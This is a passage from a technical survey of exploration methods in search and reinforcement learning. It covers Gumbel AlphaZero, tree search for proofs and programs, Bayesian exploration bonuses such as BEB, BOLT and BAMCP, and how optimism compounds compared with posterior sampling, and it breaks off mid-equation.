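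AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root so that the search tries other moves too. This does not guarantee an improvement either, because the noise can make a good policy worse.

### Gumbel AlphaZero

Like Tolpin and Shimony, Danihelka and colleagues wanted a rule with low simple regret at the root, so they replaced the existing one. Their method, Gumbel AlphaZero, first draws a random number $g(a)$ from a Gumbel distribution for each move and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior probability. The move with the highest total is then a random draw from the prior, and the $m$ moves with the highest totals are $m$ draws without replacement.

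The search simulates these moves and chooses the one with the highest value of

$$g(a)+\ln\pi(a)+\sigma(q(a)),$$

where $\sigma$ is any increasing function. If the estimates $q(a)$ are correct, the chosen move is on average at least as good as a draw from the network. The proof compares it with the move that has the highest $g(a)+\ln\pi(a)$, which is such a draw. Any other move can overtake that one only by having a higher $q(a)$. In the example with three moves, two simulations now include the best move with probability 0.49. If $\sigma$ gives enough weight to the values, the search picks it whenever it is included, so the expected value is 0.49 instead of 0.

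To divide a larger budget among the sampled moves, the search uses sequential halving. It gives every remaining move the same number of simulations, drops the worse half and repeats. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies the method to the design of chemical plants, gives the split for 200 simulations:

| Moves remaining | Simulations for each | Total |
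|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 2 | 28 | 56 |

The two finalists each receive 49 simulations in total, even if one has led throughout. A rule designed to minimise cumulative regret would give the leader more.

Danihelka and colleagues tested the method mainly with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules of the game for itself. On 9 by 9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and the Gumbel version again learned with two. With 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded MuZero on full-size Go, and Gumbel AlphaZero was competitive with AlphaZero in chess.

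These results are weaker evidence against confidence bounds than they first appear. In the tests with the fewest simulations, the search sampled as many moves as it had simulations, so each move got one and sequential halving had none left to allocate. Danihelka and colleagues credit the gain in Ms. Pac-Man to the Gumbel sampling. When the budget was large enough for the choice between sequential halving and PUCT to matter, PUCT also worked well. Danihelka and colleagues preferred sequential halving to UCB rules for simple regret partly because it was easier to tune.

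The standard Gumbel version keeps AlphaZero's rule below the root. Another version also replaces it there with one that keeps each move's share of simulations close to an improved version of the network's probabilities.

### Searching for proofs and programs

Later work has taken up the argument from simple regret. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) explains that sequential halving suits the root because the program often knows its budget in advance. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) uses sequential halving at the root to decide how to split integer optimisation problems into smaller ones, a decision that can involve many options relative to the number of simulations. PUCT is still a standard baseline. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), for example, compares several Gumbel agents with a PUCT agent on chess and 9 by 9 Go.

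Confidence bounds are also common in programs that search for mathematical proofs. In *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), each move is a tactic, a command that carries out one step of a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. The search uses PUCT with a value that is higher when fewer steps seem to remain. A language model can propose endless tactics, so the search cannot try them all even once, and it gets new ones from the model only as the number of visits to a position grows. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 8,192 simulations per search, the system proved 79.9 per cent of the 244 problems in the miniF2F test set within 32 attempts each.

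When a tactic splits a theorem into several goals, the program must prove all of them. In this case, Wang and colleagues reverse the value term so that the search favours the goal that looks hardest. This fits the value of information, because if one goal is impossible, work on the others is wasted, so the program should find out early.

*VERITAS* (2026) uses a bound closer to UCT. At each partial proof, it compares a score for generating more continuations with the scores of the partial proofs below it. Each score includes a bonus that shrinks the more that option is chosen. *Aristotle* (2025), which solves problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, also combines Monte-Carlo tree search with a learned value function, as AlphaZero does.

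Proof search has a different purpose from game search. *NanoProof* (2026) points out that its prover runs a single search for each theorem and never commits to an intermediate step. There is no root move to choose, so there is no reason for a special rule at the root. Once the search finds one complete proof, the other branches no longer matter. The value of a simulation is how much it raises the chance of finding any proof within the budget, and neither a branch's average result nor its upper confidence bound measures that directly.

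Searches for computer programs have a similar aim, since only the best program found counts. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), a language model rewrites an existing program, and the search scores the result. The search then considers every program in the tree and picks the one with the highest sum of a rank-based score and a PUCT-style bonus for few visits to rewrite next. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) does the same for models of a simulated zebrafish brain. It gives every program an equal prior, so the bonus depends only on visit counts. *MARS* (2026), an agent for automated AI research, instead uses UCT to descend from the root.

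*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rules help by comparing 30 search procedures on three mathematical problems with four language models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The greedy baseline always modified the best program found so far. Adding a UCT or PUCT bonus could improve results overall, and it helped most on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. But no procedure was reliably the best across the 12 combinations of model and problem.

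They also found that early progress predicted the final result, so they started several procedures at once, stopped those with weak early scores and gave the remaining budget to the others. With the same total budget, this did better than picking one procedure at random or running all of them to the end. This is much like sequential halving, with whole search procedures in place of moves.

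## Small worlds with many states: chains, loops and mazes

A game-playing program knows the rules, so it can simulate any position. An agent in an unfamiliar world has to explore, and it may take many unrewarded steps to reach a place where it can learn something useful. The value of the information therefore has to make up for the reward the agent gives up on the way there as well as while observing.

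### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such a world is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. It receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A bandit problem is the special case with one state. The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and acts optimally from then on. Q-values satisfy Bellman's equation,

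$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

A common test is a chain of five states. Action $a$ moves the agent one state forward and gives no reward, except in the last state, where the agent stays put and receives a reward of 10. Action $b$ gives a reward of 2 and returns the agent to the start. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and performs the other action. The best policy is always to choose $a$, which yields an average total reward of 3,677 over 1,000 steps, according to Strens (2000), *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*. Always choosing $b$ yields about 1,603.

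Without slips and with a discount factor of 0.99, the Q-values at the start are 961 for $a$ and 953 for $b$. They are close because the Q-value of $b$ is calculated for an agent that goes back to choosing $a$ at the next step. A single wrong step therefore loses little, but an agent that never finds the far end of the chain gets only 200. To find it, the agent has to choose $a$ five times in a row and give up a reward of 2 each time. An agent that picks actions at random does this on one attempt in 32.

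### Planning over beliefs

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can treat its own belief about them as part of the state. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, write the highest expected reward over the next $H$ steps, from state $s$ with belief $b$, as

$$V^*_H(b,s)=\max_a\Big\{R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid b,s,a)\,V^*_{H-1}(b',s')\Big\}.$$

Here $P(s'\mid b,s,a)$ is the transition probability averaged over the belief, and $b'$ is the agent's belief after it sees where the action led. This enlarged problem is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and its solution is the Bayes-optimal policy. This policy needs no exploration bonus, because the value of each new belief $b'$ already includes the benefit of what the agent learned.

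Suppose an agent earns 5 per step at home. A distant spot, three unrewarded steps away, pays either 10 per step, with probability 0.2, or nothing. One step there reveals which, and returning home takes one more unrewarded step. With $H$ steps left, an agent that goes to look expects

$$0.2\times10(H-3)+0.8\times5(H-5)=6H-26,$$

compared with $5H$ if it stays at home. Going is worthwhile only if more than 26 steps remain. If the agent could try the spot without travelling, as it can with the arm of a slot machine, more than four would be enough.

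An agent that plans with the average model and ignores how its belief will change treats the spot as yielding 2 per step, so it never goes there. An optimistic agent assumes the spot yields 10 per step and goes there whenever more than six steps remain. With ten steps left, going lowers its expected total reward from 50 to 34.

The exact calculation is feasible here because one observation removes all the uncertainty. In general, the number of possible beliefs grows too fast for this. With two actions and two possible results of each, there are about a trillion possible histories over 20 steps. Many of them lead to the same belief, but Sorg, Singh and Lewis point out in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that keeps learning may rarely or never return to an earlier belief. The Gittins index avoids the problem when there is a single state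 and the arms are independent, but Kolter and Ng note that it does not extend to several states.

### Bayesian Q-learning

*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) proposed replacing this calculation with a one-step value of information. It builds on Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience without a model of the world. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. It stores one number for each state and action, with no measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

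Bayesian Q-learning stores a probability distribution instead. It assumes that the total discounted reward following action $a$ in state $s$ is normally distributed with an unknown mean, which is the Q-value, and an unknown variance. The agent's joint belief about the mean and variance is a normal-gamma distribution, described by four numbers. The method also assumes that beliefs about different states and actions are independent. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that this is likely to be false, since Bellman's equation links the Q-values.

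Let $a_1$ be the action with the highest expected Q-value in the current state and $a_2$ the runner-up, with expected values $m_1$ and $m_2$. Suppose the agent learned that the true Q-value of action $a$ was $x$. Its gain would be

$$\text{Gain}_a(x)=\begin{cases}x-m_1 & \text{if } a\ne a_1 \text{ and } x>m_1,\\ m_2-x & \text{if } a=a_1 \text{ and } x<m_2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the first case, the agent learns that another action is better than the leader. In the second, it learns that the leader is worse than the runner-up. Learning anything else doesn't change its choice. The value of perfect information, $\text{VPI}(s,a)$, is the gain averaged over the agent's belief about $x$.

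Trying action $a$ lowers the expected reward by $m_1$ minus its own expected Q-value. Subtracting this loss from the value of perfect information, and dropping $m_1$ because it is the same for every action, leaves a simple rule. The agent chooses the action with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)]+\text{VPI}(s,a).$$

For example, suppose the leader has an expected Q-value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and its only rival has an expected Q-value of 9 with a standard deviation of 3. With normal beliefs, the leader scores 10.08 and the rival 9.76, so the agent chooses the leader. If the rival's standard deviation is 5, its score rises to 10.53 and the agent chooses it instead. An upper confidence bound two standard deviations above the mean would favour the rival in both cases. The rule has no separate term for the horizon, because Q-values already include discounted future rewards.

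So the value of information takes the form of an exploration bonus. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that this bonus is optimistic, because it assumes that trying an action once reveals its true Q-value, when the agent gets only one more piece of data. They suggest multiplying the bonus by a constant to correct for this but leave the idea for later work. The simplest optimistic Gittins index makes the same assumption.

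Unlike UCB1's bonus, this one doesn't grow while the agent neglects an action, so the agent may stop trying an action for good. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the true Q-values requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which this rule does not guarantee. Dearden and colleagues note that choosing actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, would restore the guarantee. But abandoning an action forever is not always a mistake, since an optimal agent with discounted rewards also does this with some arms.

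The agent also has to update its beliefs about long-run totals when it sees only one reward at a time. Dearden and colleagues tried two methods. Moment updating fills in the unseen later rewards using the mean and variance of the agent's current belief about them. It is quick but makes the agent too confident about the Q-value, because it treats a guess about later rewards almost like an observation. Mixture updating averages over the possible later totals and keeps more uncertainty, but requires numerical integration.

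### The chain, the loop and the maze

Dearden and colleagues tested the rule on the chain and two other problems. In the loop problem, two circuits of five steps start from the same state. One gives a reward of 1 per circuit, and after the first step any sequence of actions completes it. The other gives a reward of 2, but a wrong action at any of the next three states sends the agent back to the start without a reward. An agent that acts at random therefore completes the circuit with the smaller reward eight times as often as the other.

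In the maze, the agent collects up to three flags and carries them to a goal, where it receives a reward of 1 for each flag and starts again. With 33 squares and eight possible combinations of collected flags, the maze has 264 states. The agent moves in one of four directions and sometimes slips sideways.

Two of the competing methods use upper confidence bounds. Interval estimation chooses the action with the highest upper limit of a confidence interval for its future reward. Its bonus is local, because it depends only on the rewards that followed that action in the current state. In the earlier example, an agent that knows its home well gets no local bonus for setting out towards the distant spot. IEQL+, a method by Meuleau and Bourgine, passes bonuses back through the states along with the Q-values, so the agent can plan to reach a place it knows little about. A third competitor, Boltzmann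 exploration, ignores uncertainty and chooses actions at random, but is more likely to pick those with higher estimated values.

The table shows the average reward in the second phase of learning. Each phase lasted 1,000 steps in the chain and loop, and 20,000 in the maze. The last row comes from Strens, who estimated the figure for the maze.

| Method | Chain | Loop | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann exploration | 1,623 | 200 | 1,024 |
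| Interval estimation | 1,543 | 200 | 506 |
| IEQL+ | 2,557 | 293 | 253 |
| Value of information, moment updating | 2,234 | 340 | 660 |
| Value of information, mixture updating | 2,417 | 340 | 1,100 |
| Best policy | 3,677 | 400 | 1,860–1,900 |

In the chain, interval estimation did about as well as always choosing $b$, and in the loop its reward was exactly that of the poorer circuit. IEQL+ did much better in both, which suggests that an agent needs to account for uncertainty in distant states. But in the maze, IEQL+ collected slightly less reward in the second phase than in the first. The value of information gave far better results there, and Dearden and colleagues say this is because it directs the agent towards promising states after fewer observations.

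Each of these averages comes from only ten runs. In the chain, the difference between IEQL+ and the value of information is well within sampling error. In the loop, both versions of the value-based rule have a mean of 340 and a standard deviation of 91.7, which is exactly what seven runs at 400 and three at 200 would give. The agent therefore seems to have settled on the poorer circuit in three of the ten runs and never left it. In the maze, Boltzmann exploration earned 195 in the first phase, compared with 818 for the value of information with mixture updating, but it nearly caught up in the second.

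Dearden and colleagues tuned every method separately for each problem, and they warn that the results are probably somewhat optimistic. Their own method has more parameters than IEQL+ or interval estimation. Two years later, Strens ran the same problems with a simple version of Q-learning that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one. In the second phase it scored 392 in the loop and 1,135 in the maze, more than the value-based rule in both. The corresponding baseline in the 1998 experiments scored 198 and 161. So how researchers set up Q-learning can matter as much as the exploration rule.

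### Learning a model of the world

Strens got still higher scores with agents that learned a model of the world. One agent drew a model at random from its posterior and followed the best policy for that model for a while before drawing another. It scored 3,611, 398 and 1,763 in the second phase of the three problems. Keeping the same model for many steps helps because the agent then carries out a whole plan, such as walking to the end of the chain, instead of switching plans halfway. Another agent also learned a model but explored by a simple rule, with a random chance of trying the least-used action. It scored 3,450, 376 and 1,800, so much of the improvement came from learning a model. In the maze, Strens also told the agents which states could follow each state.

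*Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) combined a model with the value of information. Its agent keeps a posterior over whole models, draws several from it and computes the Q-values in each. Suppose the leading action is known to be worth 10, and another action is worth 6, 8 and 15 in three sampled models. The other action's mean is 9.67. The agent would switch to it only if the third model were true, and would then gain 5, so the value of perfect information is a third of that, or 1.67. Adding this to the mean gives a score of 11.33, which is higher than 10, so the agent tries the action.

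This removes the assumption that Q-values are independent, and the agent no longer has to repeat actions just to pass values from one state to another. But each sampled Q-value is the expected return if the agent acts optimally in that model from the next step on, as if it knew which model was true. The average can therefore be higher than what an agent that still has to learn could achieve, even before adding the bonus.

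### Bonuses that fall as 1/n

Kolter and Ng took a different approach and asked how large a bonus must be to make up for leaving future learning out of the plan. Their algorithm, the Bayesian Exploration Bonus or BEB, plans with the average model and a fixed belief but adds

$$\frac{\beta}{1+n(s,a)}$$

to the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The count $n(s,a)$ includes the agent's past observations of that action in that state and the imaginary observations that represent its prior. After each real step, the agent updates its belief and plans again.

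The size of the bonus comes from a limit on how much the agent can learn. Suppose an action has led to one state eight times and to another twice, counting the prior. The predicted probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. One more observation of the second state changes them to 0.73 and 0.27, a total change of 0.15. Kolter and Ng prove that the total change from one observation is never more than $2/(1+n)$, or 0.18 here. The agent can make at most $H$ such observations in $H$ steps, so the predictions for an action can shift by at most about $2H/(1+n)$. If rewards are at most 1, the total reward over those steps is at most $H$, so the shift can change the action's value by at most about $2H^2/(1+n)$. With $\beta=2H^2$, the bonus is therefore large enough to cover anything the Bayes-optimal policy could gain by learning.

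This makes BEB optimistic relative to the Bayes-optimal value, though not necessarily to the best value in the true world. The rest of the proof resembles the argument for UCB1. Once the agent has observed an action often enough, the action's bonus is negligible. If the agent's plan keeps it among well-observed actions, the plan is nearly Bayes-optimal. Otherwise, the agent is likely to observe something less familiar, which can happen only a limited number of times. Kolter and Ng conclude that, with high probability, BEB is within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal policy in all but order $|S||A|H^6/\varepsilon^2$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

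Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012) report in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions (Extended Version)* that the proof contained some correctable errors. They give a new analysis of BEB that also covers discounted rewards over an unlimited number of steps.

### Why guarantees for every world need 1/√n

Most earlier theory aimed for a more demanding guarantee, known as PAC-MDP. It requires that, in any world, the agent with high probability acts almost as well as the best policy for that world in all but a limited number of steps. Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB algorithm has this guarantee and uses a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$. Kolter and Ng prove that no algorithm has this guarantee if its bonus falls faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, meaning that the bonus is at most $\beta/n^p$ for some $p>1/2$.

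Their proof uses two arms. One pays 1 with probability 3/4, and the other pays a known reward slightly below 3/4. Suppose the known reward is 0.703 and the bonus is $1/n$. After 22 pulls of the better arm, there is a 16 per cent chance that at most 14 have succeeded. Its score is then at most 0.682, an average of 0.636 plus a bonus of 0.045. The agent switches to the known arm if it hasn't already, learns nothing more about the better one and loses 0.047 in every later round. A bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ would be 0.213 after 22 pulls, enough to keep an agent with 14 successes on the better arm.

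A bonus that falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$ eventually becomes too small to make up for ordinary unlucky samples. The $1/\sqrt n$ bonus reflects how wrong the agent might be, while the faster-falling one reflects how much it can still learn within its horizon. The confidence bound and the knowledge gradient differ in the same way in bandit problems.

The table compares the two bonuses for $\beta=2.5$, the value that worked best for both algorithms when Kolter and Ng tested them on the chain. They divided the chain's rewards by ten, so the largest reward is 1.

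| Observations of the action | BEB bonus, $2.5/(1+n)$ | MBIE-EB bonus, $2.5/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.079 |

The BEB bonus falls to 0.05 after 49 observations and the MBIE-EB bonus after 2,500. The chain has ten combinations of state and action, so bringing every bonus down to that level takes at least 490 steps with BEB and 25,000 with MBIE-EB. The test lasted 5,000 steps, and BEB earned more than MBIE-EB.

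An agent whose bonus shrinks more slowly keeps testing actions even when what it learns can no longer make up for the lost reward within its horizon. This extra testing is meant to make it perform well in every possible world, including unlikely ones. By contrast, Kolter and Ng show that the Bayes-optimal policy can fail to find the best policy for the true world, because it stops exploring when the expected benefit is too small.

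A bonus of $1/n$ does not always match the value of information. The bonus in the finite-horizon Gittins index, for example, falls almost as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$ while the remaining rounds far outnumber the pulls already made. Kolter and Ng instead hold $H$ fixed while $n$ grows, so the agent soon has far more past observations than steps in which to use new ones. For long horizons, their formula allows such a large bonus that it is not very informative. With $H=100$, the bonus is above 1, the largest possible reward, until the agent has tried the action about 20,000 times.

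### Too much optimism

Even for the chain, where Kolter and Ng set $H=6$, the proof requires $\beta=72$, nearly 30 times the value that worked best. Araya-López and colleagues measured the effect of an oversized bonus in their version of the chain. Over 1,000 steps, the best policy earns about 368 and always choosing $b$ earns about 160. An agent that planned with the average model and no bonus earned 230. BEB earned 343 with $\beta=1$ but only 165 with $\beta=150$, less than the agent with no bonus.

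In a marble maze where the prior already contained most of the relevant information, BEB did worse than the agent with no bonus at every value of $\beta$ tested, scoring −2.13 at best compared with −0.59. The agent had little left to learn, but the bonus still rewarded it for trying actions it had rarely taken.

Araya-López and colleagues' BOLT algorithm is optimistic about where actions lead instead of about rewards. For each action, the agent adds $\eta$ imaginary observations of that action leading to the most valuable next state. If an action has led to a good state eight times out of ten, six imaginary successes raise its predicted probability from 0.80 to 0.875. With $\eta=H$, this is enough optimism to cover anything the agent could observe in $H$ steps. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a large $\eta$ does less damage than a large $\beta$. In the chain, BOLT earned 290 with $\eta=7$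 and 279 with $\eta=150$, less than a well-tuned BEB but far more than a badly tuned one. In the marble maze, it scored −0.45 at best, slightly better than planning with no bonus.

### Bonuses based on posterior variance

A count measures uncertainty well only if each action teaches the agent about itself alone. Sorg and colleagues replace it with the agent's actual uncertainty about the model. Their bonus is

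$$\beta_R\,\sigma_{R(s,a)}+\beta_P\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma^2_{P(s'\mid s,a)}},$$

where $\sigma_{R(s,a)}$ is the posterior standard deviation of the expected reward and $\sigma^2_{P(s'\mid s,a)}$ is the posterior variance of each transition probability. These terms shrink as the agent learns, even if the world itself is random.

If the prior treats every state and action separately, the bonus falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, as in MBIE-EB. If the agent knows the world is deterministic, one trial of an action settles its effect and the bonus drops to zero. If the prior links different parts of the world, an observation in one place can change the bonus in another. Sorg and colleagues prove that, in a world drawn from the prior, their agent with high probability acts nearly optimally in all but a limited number of steps, given suitable constants and enough observations to settle each action.

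In the chain with a separate prior for each state and action, the form of the bonus hardly mattered. Over 1,000 steps, agents earned 3,465 with the variance bonus, 3,462 with $1/\sqrt n$ and 3,430 with $1/n$, and these differences were within sampling error. Agents that planned with the average model and no bonus earned 3,078. Sorg and colleagues tuned the constant separately for each bonus, and over so short a run this tuning can make up for differences in how fast the bonuses decline.

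The second test, Hunt the Wumpus, depends much more on what one observation implies about others. The agent explores a 16-square cave containing a monster and some pits. It smells a stench next to the monster and feels a breeze next to a pit, and it has one arrow. Killing the monster earns a reward of 1, every other step subtracts 0.01, and a missed shot or the agent's death ends the game. The cave is different in every game, so the agent has to reason from its prior and the few clues it finds.

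| Method | Average reward per game |
|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 0.508 |
| $1/n$ bonus | 0.293 |
| $1/\sqrt n$ bonus | 0.291 |
| Average model, no bonus | 0.266 |
| BOSS | 0.183 |

With a large $1/\sqrt n$ bonus, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions such as turning in circles. These actions earned a bonus because the agent had rarely tried them in a given square, even though it already knew what they would do. With the best constants, the count bonuses were too small to change behaviour much. The BOSS algorithm samples several models and lets the agent act as if it could choose among them at each state. With BOSS, the agent immediately turned and fired, assuming that the monster was in its line of fire.

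The variance bonus does not reward the agent for actions that teach it nothing, but, like information gain, it does not measure whether the information is useful. Sorg and colleagues observed that the agent sometimes located a few more pits after it had already found the monster.

Kawaguchi and Sato's *Prior-Free Exploration Bonus for and beyond Near Bayes-Optimal Behavior* extended the theory of near-Bayesian bonuses beyond the counting priors that Kolter and Ng used. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time and comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy for any prior that is not greatly misspecified.

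### Searching the tree of beliefs

Another way to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy is to search part of the tree of future beliefs. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, do this with BAMCP, an algorithm based on UCT. Each position in the search tree is a history of actions and results, which determines the agent's belief. As the number of simulations grows, BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy, up to a chosen numerical precision.

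Updating the belief at every simulated step would be slow, so BAMCP draws one model from the current posterior at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout. Among the simulations that reach a given point in the tree, each model still appears about as often as Bayes' rule would predict. Suppose two models are equally likely, and an action succeeds with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Of 1,000 simulations that try the action, about 500 succeed, and about 450 of those use the first model. The first model therefore accounts for about 90 per cent of the simulations that continue after a success, which matches the probability Bayes' rule gives it.

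BAMCP uses upper confidence bounds differently from interval estimation and BEB. As *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes, it uses them to choose which branches of the search tree to explore. The agent then takes the real action with the highest estimated value, with no bonus added. It explores the real world only when, in the simulated futures, what it would learn is likely to raise its later reward.

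Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with BEB and several other methods, each with its best parameter setting within a limit on planning time. In the loop problem, BAMCP earned 387.6 and BEB 386. In the maze, BAMCP earned 965 and BEB 185. They also quote a maze score of 818 for Bayesian Q-learning with mixture updating, taken from the first phase of the earlier experiments.

They also point out that BEB's early behaviour is very sensitive to the bonus, and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus. BAMCP has an exploration constant too, but they left it at 3 in every experiment and got similar results with 0.5, 1 and 5. A poor constant wastes simulations in BAMCP, but in BEB it makes the agent give up real rewards.

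## Optimistic value functions in deep reinforcement learning

An agent that plays a video game from the screen rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so a table of visit counts is of little use. It needs a neural network to estimate its Q-values and a way to judge how uncertain those estimates are. Many methods use this uncertainty to build an optimistic value function, which sets the estimate of long-run reward at the high end of the range consistent with the data. The way the agent combines uncertainty from many steps largely determines how closely this estimate approximates the value of information.

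### Games with rare rewards

The best-known test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer climbs ladders and ropes, avoids skulls and collects keys. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), the first level has 24 rooms, and the player must visit at least 15 of them and collect at least three of the four keys. Reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions, with 18 possible actions at each, and a mistake is often fatal. In Private Eye, another Atari game, a detective needs about 600 correct decisions in sequence to obtain a gun.

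Deep Sea is a simpler test that poses the same kind of difficulty. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid, drops one row at each step and chooses whether to move left or right. The treasure is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must move right at every step to reach it. With 50 rows, an agent that acts at random finds the treasure about once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

### How a bonus reaches an early action

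An agent in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge soon knows what happens when it steps towards the ladder. That step is still worth taking, because it leads to the key and to rooms the agent has never seen. A local bonus for the step itself would soon vanish, so the agent must pass later bonuses back to earlier actions, as IEQL+ does in the small mazes. If $B(s,a)$ is the local bonus, the optimistic value function satisfies

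$$Q^+(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]+B(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^+(s',a').$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 that is 70 decisions away adds 0.49 to the value of the first action. If it is 600 decisions away, like the gun in Private Eye, it adds only 0.002. A discount factor of 0.998 would raise this to 0.30. The bonus can also take a long time to affect the first action's value, because a standard Q-learning update passes information back by only one step.

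In *Upper Confidence Bounds Action-values*, White explains why upper confidence bounds are harder to obtain for Q-values than for a bandit. Each time a bandit agent pulls an arm, it sees a sample of the reward whose average it wants to estimate. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually updates a Q-value with its own estimate of the next state's value, and that estimate changes as its policy changes.

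Passing the bonus back solves only part of the problem. If two unexplored rooms have the same local bonus, $Q^+$ doesn't reflect that one might contain a large reward and the other only a small one.

### How optimism compounds

Adding bonuses step by step can also greatly exaggerate the agent's uncertainty. On a path of 25 steps, for example, the agent's estimate of the reward at each step might have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total error then has a variance of 25 × 0.01, or 0.25, and a standard deviation of 0.5. An agent that adds one standard deviation at every step gives the path a total bonus of 2.5, which would be the correct standard deviation only if the 25 errors were perfectly correlated.

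If each standard deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the number of times the agent has walked the path must grow 25-fold before the total bonus falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

The effect on the value of information is even larger. Suppose the agent knows that another path is worth 1 more than its estimate for the uncertain path. Perfect information about the uncertain path is worth 0.0042 in each later episode, where an episode is one attempt from start to finish. Trying the path lowers the expected reward by 1, so it is worthwhile only if at least 236 episodes remain. An agent that used 2.5 as the standard deviation would calculate a value of 0.58 per episode and consider the trial worthwhile with only two episodes left.

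In *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017) tested a shorter version. One action led to a single uncertain reward with a mean of 1. The other led through ten states whose rewards had a total mean of 0. The two totals were equally uncertain, but adding standard deviations made the second action's bonus $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as large as the first's. Over 500 runs, an agent that added standard deviations took much longer to settle on the better action than one that added variances. The agent that added variances also used Thompson sampling, while the other used a bonus that grew with time, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of compounding.

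Optimism can also compound across possible next states. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has visited each of them ten times. With an independent standard normal prior for each state's average reward and a noise variance of 1, the posterior standard deviation for each state is 0.30. The action's value is the average over all 100 states, so its standard deviation is only 0.03. If the agent adds one standard deviation to every state's estimate, the action's bonus is 0.30, which is ten times too large.

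### The case for posterior sampling

In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) centre their argument against standard optimistic algorithms on how these algorithms combine uncertain estimates. UCRL2, a leading example, builds a separate confidence set for each state and action, then plans for the best world in which every quantity lies within its own set. All the estimates can therefore be at their upper limits together, which is much less likely than any one of them being there.

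Posterior sampling, the method Strens used in the small mazes, instead plans for a single world drawn from the posterior. In a sampled world, some steps look better than they are and others look worse. These errors partly cancel, so the sampled total for the 25-step path has the correct standard deviation of 0.5.

Osband and Van Roy prove that the expected regret of posterior sampling, averaged over the prior, is at most about twice the bound for any optimistic algorithm that one can analyse in the standard way. They also prove that, with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ steps in total, this regret is at most of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, which is ten times as large for 100 states.

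They then measured learning times on chains of 2 to 100 states. As in Deep Sea, only the policy of always going right earned a reward on average. The number of episodes needed grew roughly as the cube of the chain's length for posterior sampling and about as the fifth power for UCRL2. Doubling the length therefore multiplied the learning time by about 8 for posterior sampling and 32 for UCRL2. The chains were not typical of the prior that posterior sampling used, so its success did not depend on a well-matched prior.

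The argument is about how existing algorithms build their confidence sets. Osband and Van Roy expect that someone will design an optimistic algorithm that uses data as efficiently as posterior sampling, but they suspect it would be too slow to compute. Posterior sampling only needs to solve one known world at a time, while the optimistic algorithm would have to search for the best world within a confidence set that accounts for how errors combine. Such a search is generally intractable even in linear bandits.

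Even with a correct measure of uncertainty, posterior sampling does not account for the value of information. In the example with the two paths, it would try the uncertain path in about one episode in 44, because the sampled total is higher than the known one that often. This rate would be the same whether one episode remained or a million. Posterior sampling also ignores actions that reveal something useful but cannot themselves be best, such as the revealing action in the bandit problem.

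### Passing back variances

O'Donoghue and colleagues keep the idea of propagating uncertainty but pass back variances instead of standard deviations. For a fixed policy $\pi$, their uncertainty Bellman equation is

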